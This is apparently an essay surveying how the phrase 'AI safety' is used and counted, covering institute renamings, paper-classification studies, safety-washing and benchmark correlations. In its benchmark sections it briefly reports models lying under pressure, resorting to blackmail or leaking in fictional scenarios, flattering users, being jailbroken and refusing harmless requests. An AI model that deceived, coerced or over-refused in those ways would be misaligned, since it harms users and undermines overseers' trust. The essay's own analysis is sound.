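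The word "always" is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which made biased outputs and systemic discrimination part of one of its four priorities, but it fits the published tests better. The minister also wrote only that the work did not "centre" on bias, which would be true even if a few researchers had studied it all along. His denial was presumably meant for people who feared that the institute would police speech, much as critics of "woke AI" did in Washington. Whether the broad meaning of safety caused that hostility is part of the larger argument over how broad the term should be.

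The plan for the institute had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. The minister used "security" to mean protecting the country from people who use AI to do harm, which the plan would have called preventing misuse and counted as safety. Someone who knew only the plan's definition might have expected the renamed institute to work mainly on protecting companies' AI systems.

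Lin and colleagues want "safety" to refer to unintended harm and "security" to deliberate attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. If the danger is noise on the line, she can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which Bob can recalculate to see whether anything changed. If the danger is Eve, who wants to alter the message, the checksum is useless because Eve can calculate a new one. Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. Because the two threats require different defenses, people who use one word for both may choose the wrong defense.

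Few of the test cases are as clear-cut as Alice's message. On this view, the pedestrian and the loan model are safety problems, provided nobody hacked the car or rigged the data. The escaped system would be one too, because the danger comes from its own goals and not from an outside attacker. An institute that limited its work to "security" in this sense would therefore have to ignore loss of control. The weapon recipe is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues treat a user who tricks a model past its filters as an attacker, which makes the case a security problem, but a model that answers a plain request has simply failed to refuse. The International AI Safety Report put malicious use under safety in the same year that the British minister moved it under security, and the UK institute was to house the report's secretariat.

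The distinction would be hard to express in Chinese, where 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. A Chinese official reading a literal translation of the institute's old and new names might see no change. China signed the Declaration in 2023. English-speaking readers who take *anquan* to mean only safety or only security can misjudge what a Chinese text commits anyone to.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AISI*, an unofficial reference page. The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained at the time of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security, and said the centre would promote American innovation while checking that systems met national security standards. Both governments thus wanted to dissociate their institutes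 from the control of speech, though Britain did so by adopting the word "security" and Lutnick did so while objecting to how others had used it.

### Official words in 2026

By June 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute had become part of the Cabinet Office and described its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". This description uses neither "safety" nor "security". The mission is still limited to advanced systems, as in the 2023 plan, but does not specify the kinds of risk, so it covers the escaped system whatever the institute is called. In 2023 the mission was to "minimise surprise"; the institute now also develops and tests ways of reducing the risks.

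"Safety" remained in use elsewhere. Bengio's group kept it in the title of the second International AI Safety Report, published in 2026, and American state legislators still used it for laws about chatbots and children. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the agreement was voluntary and provided for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Its title uses Bostrom and Yudkowsky's word for the machine they feared, but omits "safety" and doesn't specify which harms the auditor should look for.

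## Counting how the phrase is used

Suppose that in one year writers use the phrase "AI safety" 100 times, and 90 of those uses refer to preventing a catastrophe. Some years later they use it 3,000 times, 300 of them with that meaning. The share of uses with that meaning has fallen from 90% to 10%, but the number has more than tripled.

People who fear dilution and people who deny it could both cite these figures. In the early year, nine in ten uses of "AI safety" referred to catastrophe. Later only one in ten did, so the older meaning has become harder to convey. Yet the number of uses referring to catastrophe also rose, from 90 to 300. A researcher who counted only the phrase would see its use grow from 100 to 3,000 and miss both changes.

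### Counting words

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. "Safe", "safety" and "safely", counted together, appeared 13 times in 2016, 121 times in 2019, 24 times in 2021 and 687 times in 2024. "Ethics" never appeared more than seven times in a year. These are raw totals, so some of the growth may be due only to OpenAI publishing more.

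A word's count can stay fairly steady while its meaning changes. "Policy" appeared 143 times in the OpenAI texts counted for 2017 and 122 times in those for 2024. In 2017 OpenAI's writers mostly used the word in its reinforcement learning sense, the rule by which a system chooses its next action. By 2024 they were often writing about usage policies and proposals for governments.

Wilfley and colleagues also looked at the words around "safety". In 2019 many of the phrases referred to Safety Gym, OpenAI's test platform for reinforcement learning. Between 2020 and 2022 they included "safety bounty" and "safety incident", and by 2025 "safety check" and "safety testing". The word had moved from laboratory experiments towards company procedures. This is some evidence of a change in use, but it doesn't show which harms the writers had in mind, since a company could do "safety testing" to catch pathogen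 recipes or swear words.

Word choice also varied with the audience. Some form of "ethics" appeared in 17.2% of the OpenAI research publications they reviewed but only 3.8% of the website articles. Anyone who compared early research papers with later web pages could therefore mistake a change of audience for a change of vocabulary.

Nerlich counted the phrase "AI safety" in the news but did not sort the harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted articles from several countries by the kind of AI risk they reported, and found that coverage differed between countries for every kind except privacy and security. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) also classified news by harm. Both studies sorted harms whether or not a journalist called them safety. Combining Nerlich's method with theirs would show which harms journalists put under the phrase.

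### Reviews of published research

For *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their searches until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. They found that research had increased markedly since 2015, driven most of all by work on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model reaches its answers. Papers on AI ethics had been increasing since 2003, but there were few on AI policy before 2018.

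Krueger remembers his colleagues adopting the label "AI safety" around 2015, but this growth can't confirm his account, because only one of the 13 searches was for "AI safety" or "safe AI". Another was for "adversarial examples", inputs altered to fool a model. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical papers in the results, 249, and many of their authors may never have thought of their work as AI safety. The count probably also misses much of the work on catastrophe. Juric and colleagues noted that people in the field published many of their ideas only on blogs, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research.

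In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) wanted to test the common assumption that AI safety work is mainly about existential risk. They worried that this assumption would exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

The review searched two databases on 1 November 2023 for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. It found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. It kept 383 after removing papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no safety reason for the research, or applied only to one narrow use.

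Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning errors or unusual cases in the data, such as photographs with the wrong labels. A lack of monitoring, which includes models that nobody can interpret, came second, and badly specified systems came third. Papers on existential risk from superintelligent machines fell under the rarest type, "undesirable behaviour". They concluded that the breadth of the research challenges the view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They proposed treating the field as a continuation of older work on the safety of technology, but said existential risk still deserves study.

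This is good evidence that peer-reviewed research on making AI safe covers far more than catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence about how the phrase is used. Statisticians have long called a method "robust" if outliers have little effect on it, so a search for "robust" was likely to find many papers on outliers, even though the later screening removed those that gave no safety reason. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, as well as most preprints and company research, and they acknowledged this limit. The omission leads to an undercount of concern about extinction, because people who fear extinction have done much of their writing in those places.

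### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied researchers who publish at conferences. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a trial on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords let in many irrelevant ones, so they used a language model to judge the remaining 11,831 papers, of which it kept 6,442.

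They then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety author and 68.2% for those involving an ethics author. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the camps counts against each camp separately but only once in the total. For every 100 collaborations between two safety authors, the percentages imply about 77 between two ethics authors and 36 between the camps, which gives 100 out of 136 for safety, 77 out of 113 for ethics, and 177 out of 213 overall.

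This calculation allows for only two groups, yet 51% of the authors in the network had papers that matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these people out of the 83.1% or assigned each of them to one side. In both cases, the figure makes the field look more neatly divided than it is.

In the network, a chain of at most five co-authorships connected 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. If the labels had been assigned at random, 21.5% of the mixed pairs would have been connected, so the two groups do differ, but part of the pattern is that ethics researchers are scattered. Social distance could help a phrase keep two meanings, because people who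 rarely work together have fewer occasions to notice that they use it differently, but the network doesn't show whether that happened.

### Counting safety papers at conferences

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, asked whether research on harm to Black people had grown along with research on AI safety. They had a language model classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The model first sorted every paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, then rechecked the safety and ethics papers using longer instructions. A second model repeated the work on a sample and agreed with the first on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, and on 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was a main concern.

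By this count, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Most of the rise came after 2023, when there were 160. Ethics papers also increased, but stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. There were 1,213 of them in 2025, the first year in which safety papers outnumbered them.

Silva and Oduro deliberately defined safety narrowly, much as AI companies do in their own safety frameworks. Their definition covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Even so, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling a hostile system, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72% of the papers.

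The figure of 28 is a low estimate of concern about catastrophe, because the classification records a paper's topic more reliably than its author's reasons. A researcher may study interpretability because she fears a system that hides its aims, but not mention this in the abstract. Another may work on attacks that get past a chatbot's safeguards without saying whether he is worried that the chatbot will help someone make a pathogen or that it will produce insults.

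The data on agent foundations closely resemble the invented example. This field, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would behave, is close to the theoretical work Soares described at MIRI. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Given the totals for those years, that means six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. The amount of work at these conferences therefore did not shrink, though numbers this small are only suggestive.

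*Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI safety research neglects addiction to chatbots and the loss of skills through dependence on them. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched papers from the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences for words such as "safe", "harm", "risk" and "jailbreak", and for particular harms such as "hate" and "misinformation". They found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. Only ten papers in 2025 dealt with effects on thinking or mental health, the area closest to the teenager's suicide.

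### Deciding what counts before counting

In 2025, safety papers made up 12% of conference papers by one count and 6.4% by the other. The two groups of conferences overlap heavily, so most of the difference probably comes from how each count defines a safety paper, and that definition is disputed.

One way to compare the rules is to apply them to three imaginary papers: one on a lending model that discriminates by race, one on an image classifier that an attacker can fool, and one on a superintelligent machine that escapes control.

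| Study | Lending model | Image classifier | Escaped machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Safety, if the paper mentions ethics | Safety | Safety, under the heading of AI ethics |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Safety only if it uses a word such as "safe" or "robust" | Safety | Safety |
| Roytburg and Miller | Ethics | Safety | Safety |
| Silva and Oduro | Ethics | Reliability | Safety |
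| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Safety | Safety | Safety, if it uses a word such as "harm" or "risk" |

Of the three, only the escaped machine could count as safety under every rule. Juric and colleagues, however, treated ethics as a branch of AI safety and put searches for "existential risk" and "friendly AI" in that branch. They therefore classified Yudkowsky's subject as ethics, the term his opponents now prefer.

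Silva and Oduro measured how much the choice of classification rule matters by comparing their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 papers that both teams had classified. The labels mostly agreed on ethics. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27.3% as safety, 31.0% as reliability, 32.1% as general machine learning and 9.6% as ethics. Both teams used language models and checked them against human judgement, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Unlike Silva and Oduro, Roytburg and Miller counted robustness and explainability as safety.

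Counting with a broad rule therefore tends to produce a broad field, as it did for Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, while a narrow rule tends to exclude discrimination from safety. Silva and Oduro admit that their definition partly guarantees the exclusion, so they added a check that doesn't depend on that definition. For each of the 254 papers in which race was an important subject, the language model recorded whether the abstract described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics. Only three used safety terms. The rest included papers showing that filters against toxic language penalise speakers of African American English, although many companies call such filters a safety measure.

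This is better evidence of how researchers use the word than any of the totals. It counts against Nelson's view that the broad meaning was always the normal one, at least among people who published at these ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. That may be a narrow group, since lawyers, campaigners and officials rarely write machine learning conference papers.

Growth rates are more reliable than totals, because a counting rule that is too generous in 2022 will probably be too generous in 2025 as well. Under Chalkidis and Søgaard's broad rule, the share of safety papers grew by about a third between 2022 and 2025. Under Silva and Oduro's narrower rule, it more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. If anything, the narrower kind of work has become a larger part of the broader kind at these conferences, which is not what we would expect if the term had simply been diluted. But much of that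 growth was in work on attacking and constraining chatbots, which someone who reserves "safety" for preventing extinction might not see as the same subject.

Counting papers by a fixed definition of "AI safety" cannot show that the phrase's meaning has changed. If writers stopped using it for catastrophe and began using it for rude chatbots, a program that applied the same definition every year would still count the same kind of paper.

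### Asking researchers

Surveys have the same difficulty. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, described AI safety to them as work to make systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Only 3% said they were not at all familiar with it, and 15% said they were very familiar. About 68% thought the field should give it more priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016.

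That rise might mean that researchers had grown more worried. It might also mean that the second survey described something easier to support, since few people would oppose trustworthy systems. The 2021 report acknowledges that different definitions could explain the change. More importantly, a survey that gives respondents a definition can't show how they define the phrase themselves. A survey about the meaning of the phrase would leave it undefined, show people the seven test cases and ask which of them are matters of AI safety. Repeating the questions every few years would show whether people had become more likely to count the loan model as AI safety or less likely to count the escaped system.

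### A direct measure of meaning

None of these studies sorted dated uses of the phrase "AI safety" by what the writer meant, which Kitsik's test for broadening requires. Doing so would not be especially difficult.

A team could take several kinds of source dating back at least to 2010, such as newspapers, parliamentary debates, company websites, conference papers and online forums. From each source it would draw 400 uses of the phrase per year, or all of them in years with fewer. It would remove dates and authors' names, then have two people read the paragraph around each use and mark which of the seven test cases the writer's meaning would cover. They could also answer "can't tell", and a growing number of those answers would suggest that the phrase had become vaguer.

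The labellers would judge what each writer meant, so people who disagree about the proper meaning of "safety" could still agree on the labels. Some circularity would remain, because the team would have chosen the seven cases. But a reader who preferred other categories could regroup the results, which isn't possible when a study reports only a total for "safety".

The team would need to check that the two labellers agreed more often than chance would explain. If each of them said "yes" to 77% of the papers at random, they would still agree on about 65% of them (0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23). Silva and Oduro reported a measure that corrects for this. Their two models agreed about papers' main concerns 85% of the time, which gave a moderate corrected score of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement.

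If 10% of the 400 uses carried the catastrophic meaning, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. If the phrase appeared 3,000 times that year, roughly 210 to 390 of those uses would carry that meaning. The team should publish both the share and this estimated number because, as the invented example shows, they can move in opposite directions.

A count should also report each source separately. In the invented example, all 100 early uses might come from researchers who fear extinction. Those researchers might still use the phrase 100 times a year, 90 of them about catastrophe, while journalists, companies and officials use it 2,900 times, 210 of them about catastrophe. The overall share would still fall from 90% to 10%, although none of the original users had changed what they meant. People who complain that the field has abandoned its purpose would then be wrong, because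 the change would have come from outsiders who no longer understand the phrase.

Software could do part of this with less labour. *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field* (2020) describes a method that represents each word by its typical neighbours in each year, then measures whether the word is moving towards one of two reference words. In AI papers, for example, "style" drifted towards "semantic". A researcher could track "safety" between "extinction" and "harassment" in the same way. But the method gives each word only one position per year, so "safety" would sit in the middle whether writers were split evenly between the two meanings or all meant something in between. It also can't show why a word moved, so it would work best as a quick check on the hand-labelled samples.

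To measure whether the older meaning had become harder to convey, the team could show the same paragraphs to ordinary readers and ask which test cases came to mind. If a writer meant the escaped system and most readers thought of the swearing chatbot, the phrase would have failed to convey the intended meaning in that case. Repeating the test without the surrounding paragraph would show how much the context helps.

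## Safety-washing: the charge that companies exploit the phrase

Hotels often ask guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment, which also cuts the hotels' laundry bills. Critics call this greenwashing, the practice of making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. In *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Scholl (2022) predicted that something similar would happen in AI alignment, because more people would have a reason to present their work as part of the field as it attracted money and attention.

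Scholl's main example was a new company that trained language models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the company's reasoning, the work helped alignment because it collected feedback about what people want, which is often software that can act for them. By that logic, almost any popular product would count as alignment research.

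Scholl had searched for the word before posting and found little, but a reader who had worked on AI ethics recalled hearing it often in 2018. If the reader remembers correctly, people concerned with present harms were making the accusation before people who feared extinction reinvented it.

*Beware safety washing*, an Effective Altruism Forum post drafted before its writer came across Scholl's, defines safety-washing as a company misleading people into thinking that its products are safe or that safety is a high priority for it. The methods it lists include choosing the most convenient approach to safety, setting up a safety team with little power, and using "safety" to mean that a product is unbiased or inoffensive.

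### Four conditions

Safety-washing means benefiting from a safety claim that the evidence doesn't support and that misleads an audience. A company would fit this description if it advertised its chatbot as the safest ever made because it swears less than the last one. If the company could also show that the new chatbot hurt fewer people, the claim would have some support and the advertisement would be ordinary marketing. If the advertisement said only that the chatbot swears less, it would mislead nobody. A volunteer who repeated the slogan because she misread a chart would be making a mistake, but she would gain nothing from it.

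The hardest part of the charge to prove is that a claim misled anyone. One reader of Scholl's post couldn't imagine a smart person believing the software company's claim, and thought such claims work mainly on politicians, the public, and researchers who want to feel better about their jobs. Those researchers would be misled by their own claims.

None of the four conditions involves intent. Scholl guessed that people who sincerely care about the environment put up some of the towel signs, and a researcher's sincere but unsupported claim can mislead a legislator as badly as a lie. Intent does affect how much blame the speaker deserves and whether the speaker is likely to stop once somebody points out the problem. A company that repeats a claim after researchers have publicly shown it to be unsupported is open to the more serious charge of *exploiting* the phrase "AI safety", which outsiders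 can seldom prove without seeing the company's internal messages.

### Measuring it

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, looked for a test that doesn't depend on knowing a company's motives. They worried that a company could train a bigger model, see its "safety" scores rise along with all its other scores, and report the rise as progress on safety.

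They first gave each model a single score for general ability. They took results from 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions, and rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most across models. This sum, the capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. If all 12 benchmarks had equal weight, a model one standard deviation above average on each would score about 3.5. The published scores run from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for a very small Qwen model.

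Next they ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability and safety rankings. Five models that come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on capability and 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 4th on safety have a correlation of 90%. If the order were reversed, the correlation would be −100%. Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. They treated anything below 40% as low.

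These are some of their results for 26 chat models:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of long passages, used in research on scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving replies that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
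| Resisting tricks written by people to get past safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not seeking power or doing harm in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Benchmarks of the same kind could differ in how strongly they correlated with capability. Older robustness tests, which reword a question to confuse a model, had fairly high correlations, while tests using jailbreaks, the tricks for getting past safeguards, did not. Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which benchmarks measure something separate from capability.

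The choice of formula alone can determine how closely a calibration measure tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, on which lower is better, adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to a second term, accuracy multiplied by one minus accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has no gap and scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always reports 100% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. The second model is overconfident but gets the better score because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy in chat models, but only 20.1% for a measure based on the gap alone.

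"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability, which lets people present capability gains as safety progress, "intentionally or not". According to the paper, this happens because people tend to accept work as safety research when a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, because companies want to look responsible, and because researchers want grants. It recommended that developers report how closely each new safety benchmark correlates with capability, and that they not claim improved safety unless safety had improved more than capability.

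In the discussion under Scholl's post, researchers had already argued over a different remedy, a questionnaire asking researchers to explain how their paper reduces existential risk. A critic replied that people can find such an explanation for most papers, so the form would encourage more empty claims. A supporter answered that a written explanation at least gives critics something specific to dispute. A correlation is harder to get around with a plausible argument than a questionnaire is, but it requires a benchmark, and few benchmarks test whether a machine would try to escape control.

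Ren and colleagues also called alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research on machine learning safety. Their data don't support so broad a claim, because they tested whether people prefer a model's replies, which nobody at MIRI would have accepted as a test of alignment. Their finding that MT-Bench measures safety poorly counts against MT-Bench, and against companies that present such results as alignment, but has little bearing on Soares's rocket problem.

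They also judged that the weapons benchmark is generally not prone to safetywashing, because more capable models do worse on it. That holds for a company that builds bigger models. But a company that releases a small model could advertise an excellent score without having done any safety work, because the model knows too little to explain how to make nerve agents.

### What later tests have found

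The 2024 study's percentages describe models that are now old. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models in a similar order. Capability benchmarks usually did, but benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often agreed weakly or not at all. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability, positively or negatively, than with one another. The findings held when Desai and colleagues analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

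One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. A question might say that Maria and John often go to the gym together and ask who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers, including Google DeepMind, were reporting a version of BBQ as a safety measure although it mostly tracked capability. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Continuing the practice after a warning makes the charge more serious, although a company might also keep an old benchmark so that customers can compare models.

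Desai and colleagues also found that models which refuse harmful requests more often tend to refuse harmless ones more often. A company could therefore raise its refusal score by making its chatbot refuse more requests of all kinds. To judge such a score, readers also need to know how often the chatbot refuses harmless requests.

A bad scoring rule can rank a model that makes no judgement above models that do. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. R-Judge's headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, so its score is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69. Five of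 the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

Some kinds of safety get worse as models improve. In the same study, models with more knowledge did better at customer-service tasks but were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, found that across 27 models, those trained with more computing power gave more accurate answers but were less honest. A more accurate model can still say what it believes to be false. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several other benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own, though it did not independently check these results.

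These findings warrant some caution, since a strong pattern can appear by chance in a small sample of models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

Safety benchmarks that are distinct from capability also don't all measure the same thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused nine benchmarks that Ren and colleagues' method had marked as distinct from capability. Three jailbreak tests agreed closely, but otherwise many of the benchmarks had very low correlations with one another. A model that resists jailbreaks may still flatter its users. A company that reports one good result as proof that its model is "safe" is therefore overclaiming, even if the benchmark passes Ren and colleagues' test. *How Should AI Safety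 Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, recommends that designers borrow established risk management methods and state what their benchmarks cannot measure.

### Can capability gains be real safety?

Calling progress "washing" seems unfair when people benefit from it. A self-driving car that gets better at recognising pedestrians hits fewer of them, whether the improvement came from a safety team or from a bigger model. Similarly, if TruthfulQA scores rise because models have learned more facts, a patient who asks about vaccines still gets a better answer.

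Ren and colleagues accept part of this, writing that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. But they argue that safety researchers should work on problems that won't shrink as models grow, and that a company shouldn't get credit for safety research it didn't do.

The objection therefore holds for the claim "This model is safer than the last one," which can be true whatever caused the improvement. It doesn't hold for "Our safety research made this model safer," which is false if the improvement came from a larger training run. Ren and colleagues' recommendation that developers not claim improved safety without a disproportionate gain would rule out both statements, which is too strict because the first can be true.

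The car is also a favourable example because its danger comes from incompetence, which greater ability reduces. Greater ability makes the weapon recipe more dangerous, since a better chemist gives better instructions. *SafeRBench* (2025) found both effects in reasoning models. Larger models were generally more aware of danger and gave less risky answers, but beyond a certain size they could become overly helpful. One very large Qwen model often treated malicious requests as if they came from a scientist with a reasonable hypothesis. A claim that such a model is "safer" should specify which harm has become less likely, because a model can cause fewer accidents without being harder to misuse.

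### The equivocation argument

The charge that companies exploit the phrase "AI safety" usually concerns a switch between two of its meanings. Logicians call such a switch equivocation. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. "AI safety" can mean enforcing content rules or preventing catastrophe.
2. A company shows that its chatbot follows content rules, for instance by refusing rude requests.
3. The company describes this as progress on AI safety without saying which kind.
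4. Its audience takes it as progress on preventing catastrophe.
5. Following content rules is little evidence that a system won't cause a catastrophe.
6. So the company gets credit for preventing catastrophe that it has not earned.

The term "AI safety" clearly has two meanings, and companies do publish results on refusals. The claim that success in one sense is weak evidence of success in the other also has decent support. If benchmarks that share the label "refusal" often rank models differently, a good refusal score can hardly show how a model will behave when it runs unsupervised for a day. Someone who accepts the bridge argument would reply that practice on small problems teaches methods for large ones. That is a reason to do the research, but it doesn't make a politeness score evidence of how an escaped system would behave.

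The argument is weaker when applied to how companies report their results in system cards, the long documents that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 reports how well the model avoided disallowed content separately from tests for dangerous biological, cyber and self-improvement abilities, which fall under the company's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 likewise separates breaches of the company's usage policy from the tests on weapons and autonomy that its Responsible Scaling Policy calls for. Cards from 2026 have kept this separation. Whatever their other faults, these documents let readers distinguish a model's results on hateful text from its results on nerve agents.

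But few people read the technical reports. A slogan such as "our safest model yet" does not distinguish between kinds of safety, and neither does a single safety score, which Wang and colleagues expect developers to use when they choose between models. The equivocation argument therefore applies better to advertisements, interviews and summary scores than to technical reports.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the phrase "AI safety" leads audiences to credit companies with preventing extinction. The safety-washing charge also conflicts with the complaint about safety theater, since a customer who hears "AI safety" as an excuse for censorship won't give a company that credit. Both complaints can be true only if they concern different people, such as irritated users for safety theater and busy legislators or charitable funders for safety-washing.

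A company may also use the wide meaning sincerely. A commenter on *Beware safety washing* described a researcher who thinks AI could kill many people through faulty weapons or medical diagnoses, but who finds the arguments that it could cause human extinction flimsy. The researcher leads a team working on existing systems and describes its work as AI safety. The commenter feared that people would use "safety-washing" to attack anyone with a different idea of safety. The post's writer agreed that this would be bad but wanted to distinguish companies that care about sexist output for its own sake from those that work on it because it is easier than preventing a catastrophe and passes for the same thing. Only the latter are safety-washing, though both may publish identical results.

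### The opposite charge

Critics concerned with present harms make the same accusation in reverse. They say companies talk about future catastrophe because rules for machines that don't exist yet cost them little, while a duty to test loan models for discrimination or protect teenagers from chatbots would cost them money now. The cuts to trust and safety teams that troubled Lazar and Nelson fit this account.

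The charge meets the four conditions if a company's talk of catastrophe misleads legislators about where harm is occurring and wins the company lighter rules. Budget cuts alone don't establish that. Better evidence would be a company's opposition to a particular bill on present harms on the grounds that extinction mattered more. OpenAI's public support for Adam's Law, which protects children who use chatbots, is evidence against the charge, although companies sometimes support a law because they expect it to pass anyway.

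Some people who fear human extinction accuse the same companies of safety-washing for a third reason. Another commenter on *Beware safety washing* called it "existential safety washing" and said the companies' safety teams had placated people who would otherwise have campaigned for a moratorium on building AGI. Ethics researchers can thus accuse a team working on catastrophic risk of drawing attention away from present harm, while people who fear extinction accuse the same team of making the danger look under control.

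These charges all concern what companies say. A company's decisions are better evidence, especially when safety would require it to give something up, and two large developers made such decisions in 2026.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

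On 24 February 2026 the company released version 3.0 without the pledge. The new version includes risk reports, a safety roadmap, provisions for external review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) still described the policy as its voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks.

Anthropic publicly explained why it had narrowed its safety pledge. It had hoped that the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but this had not happened. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's warning that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

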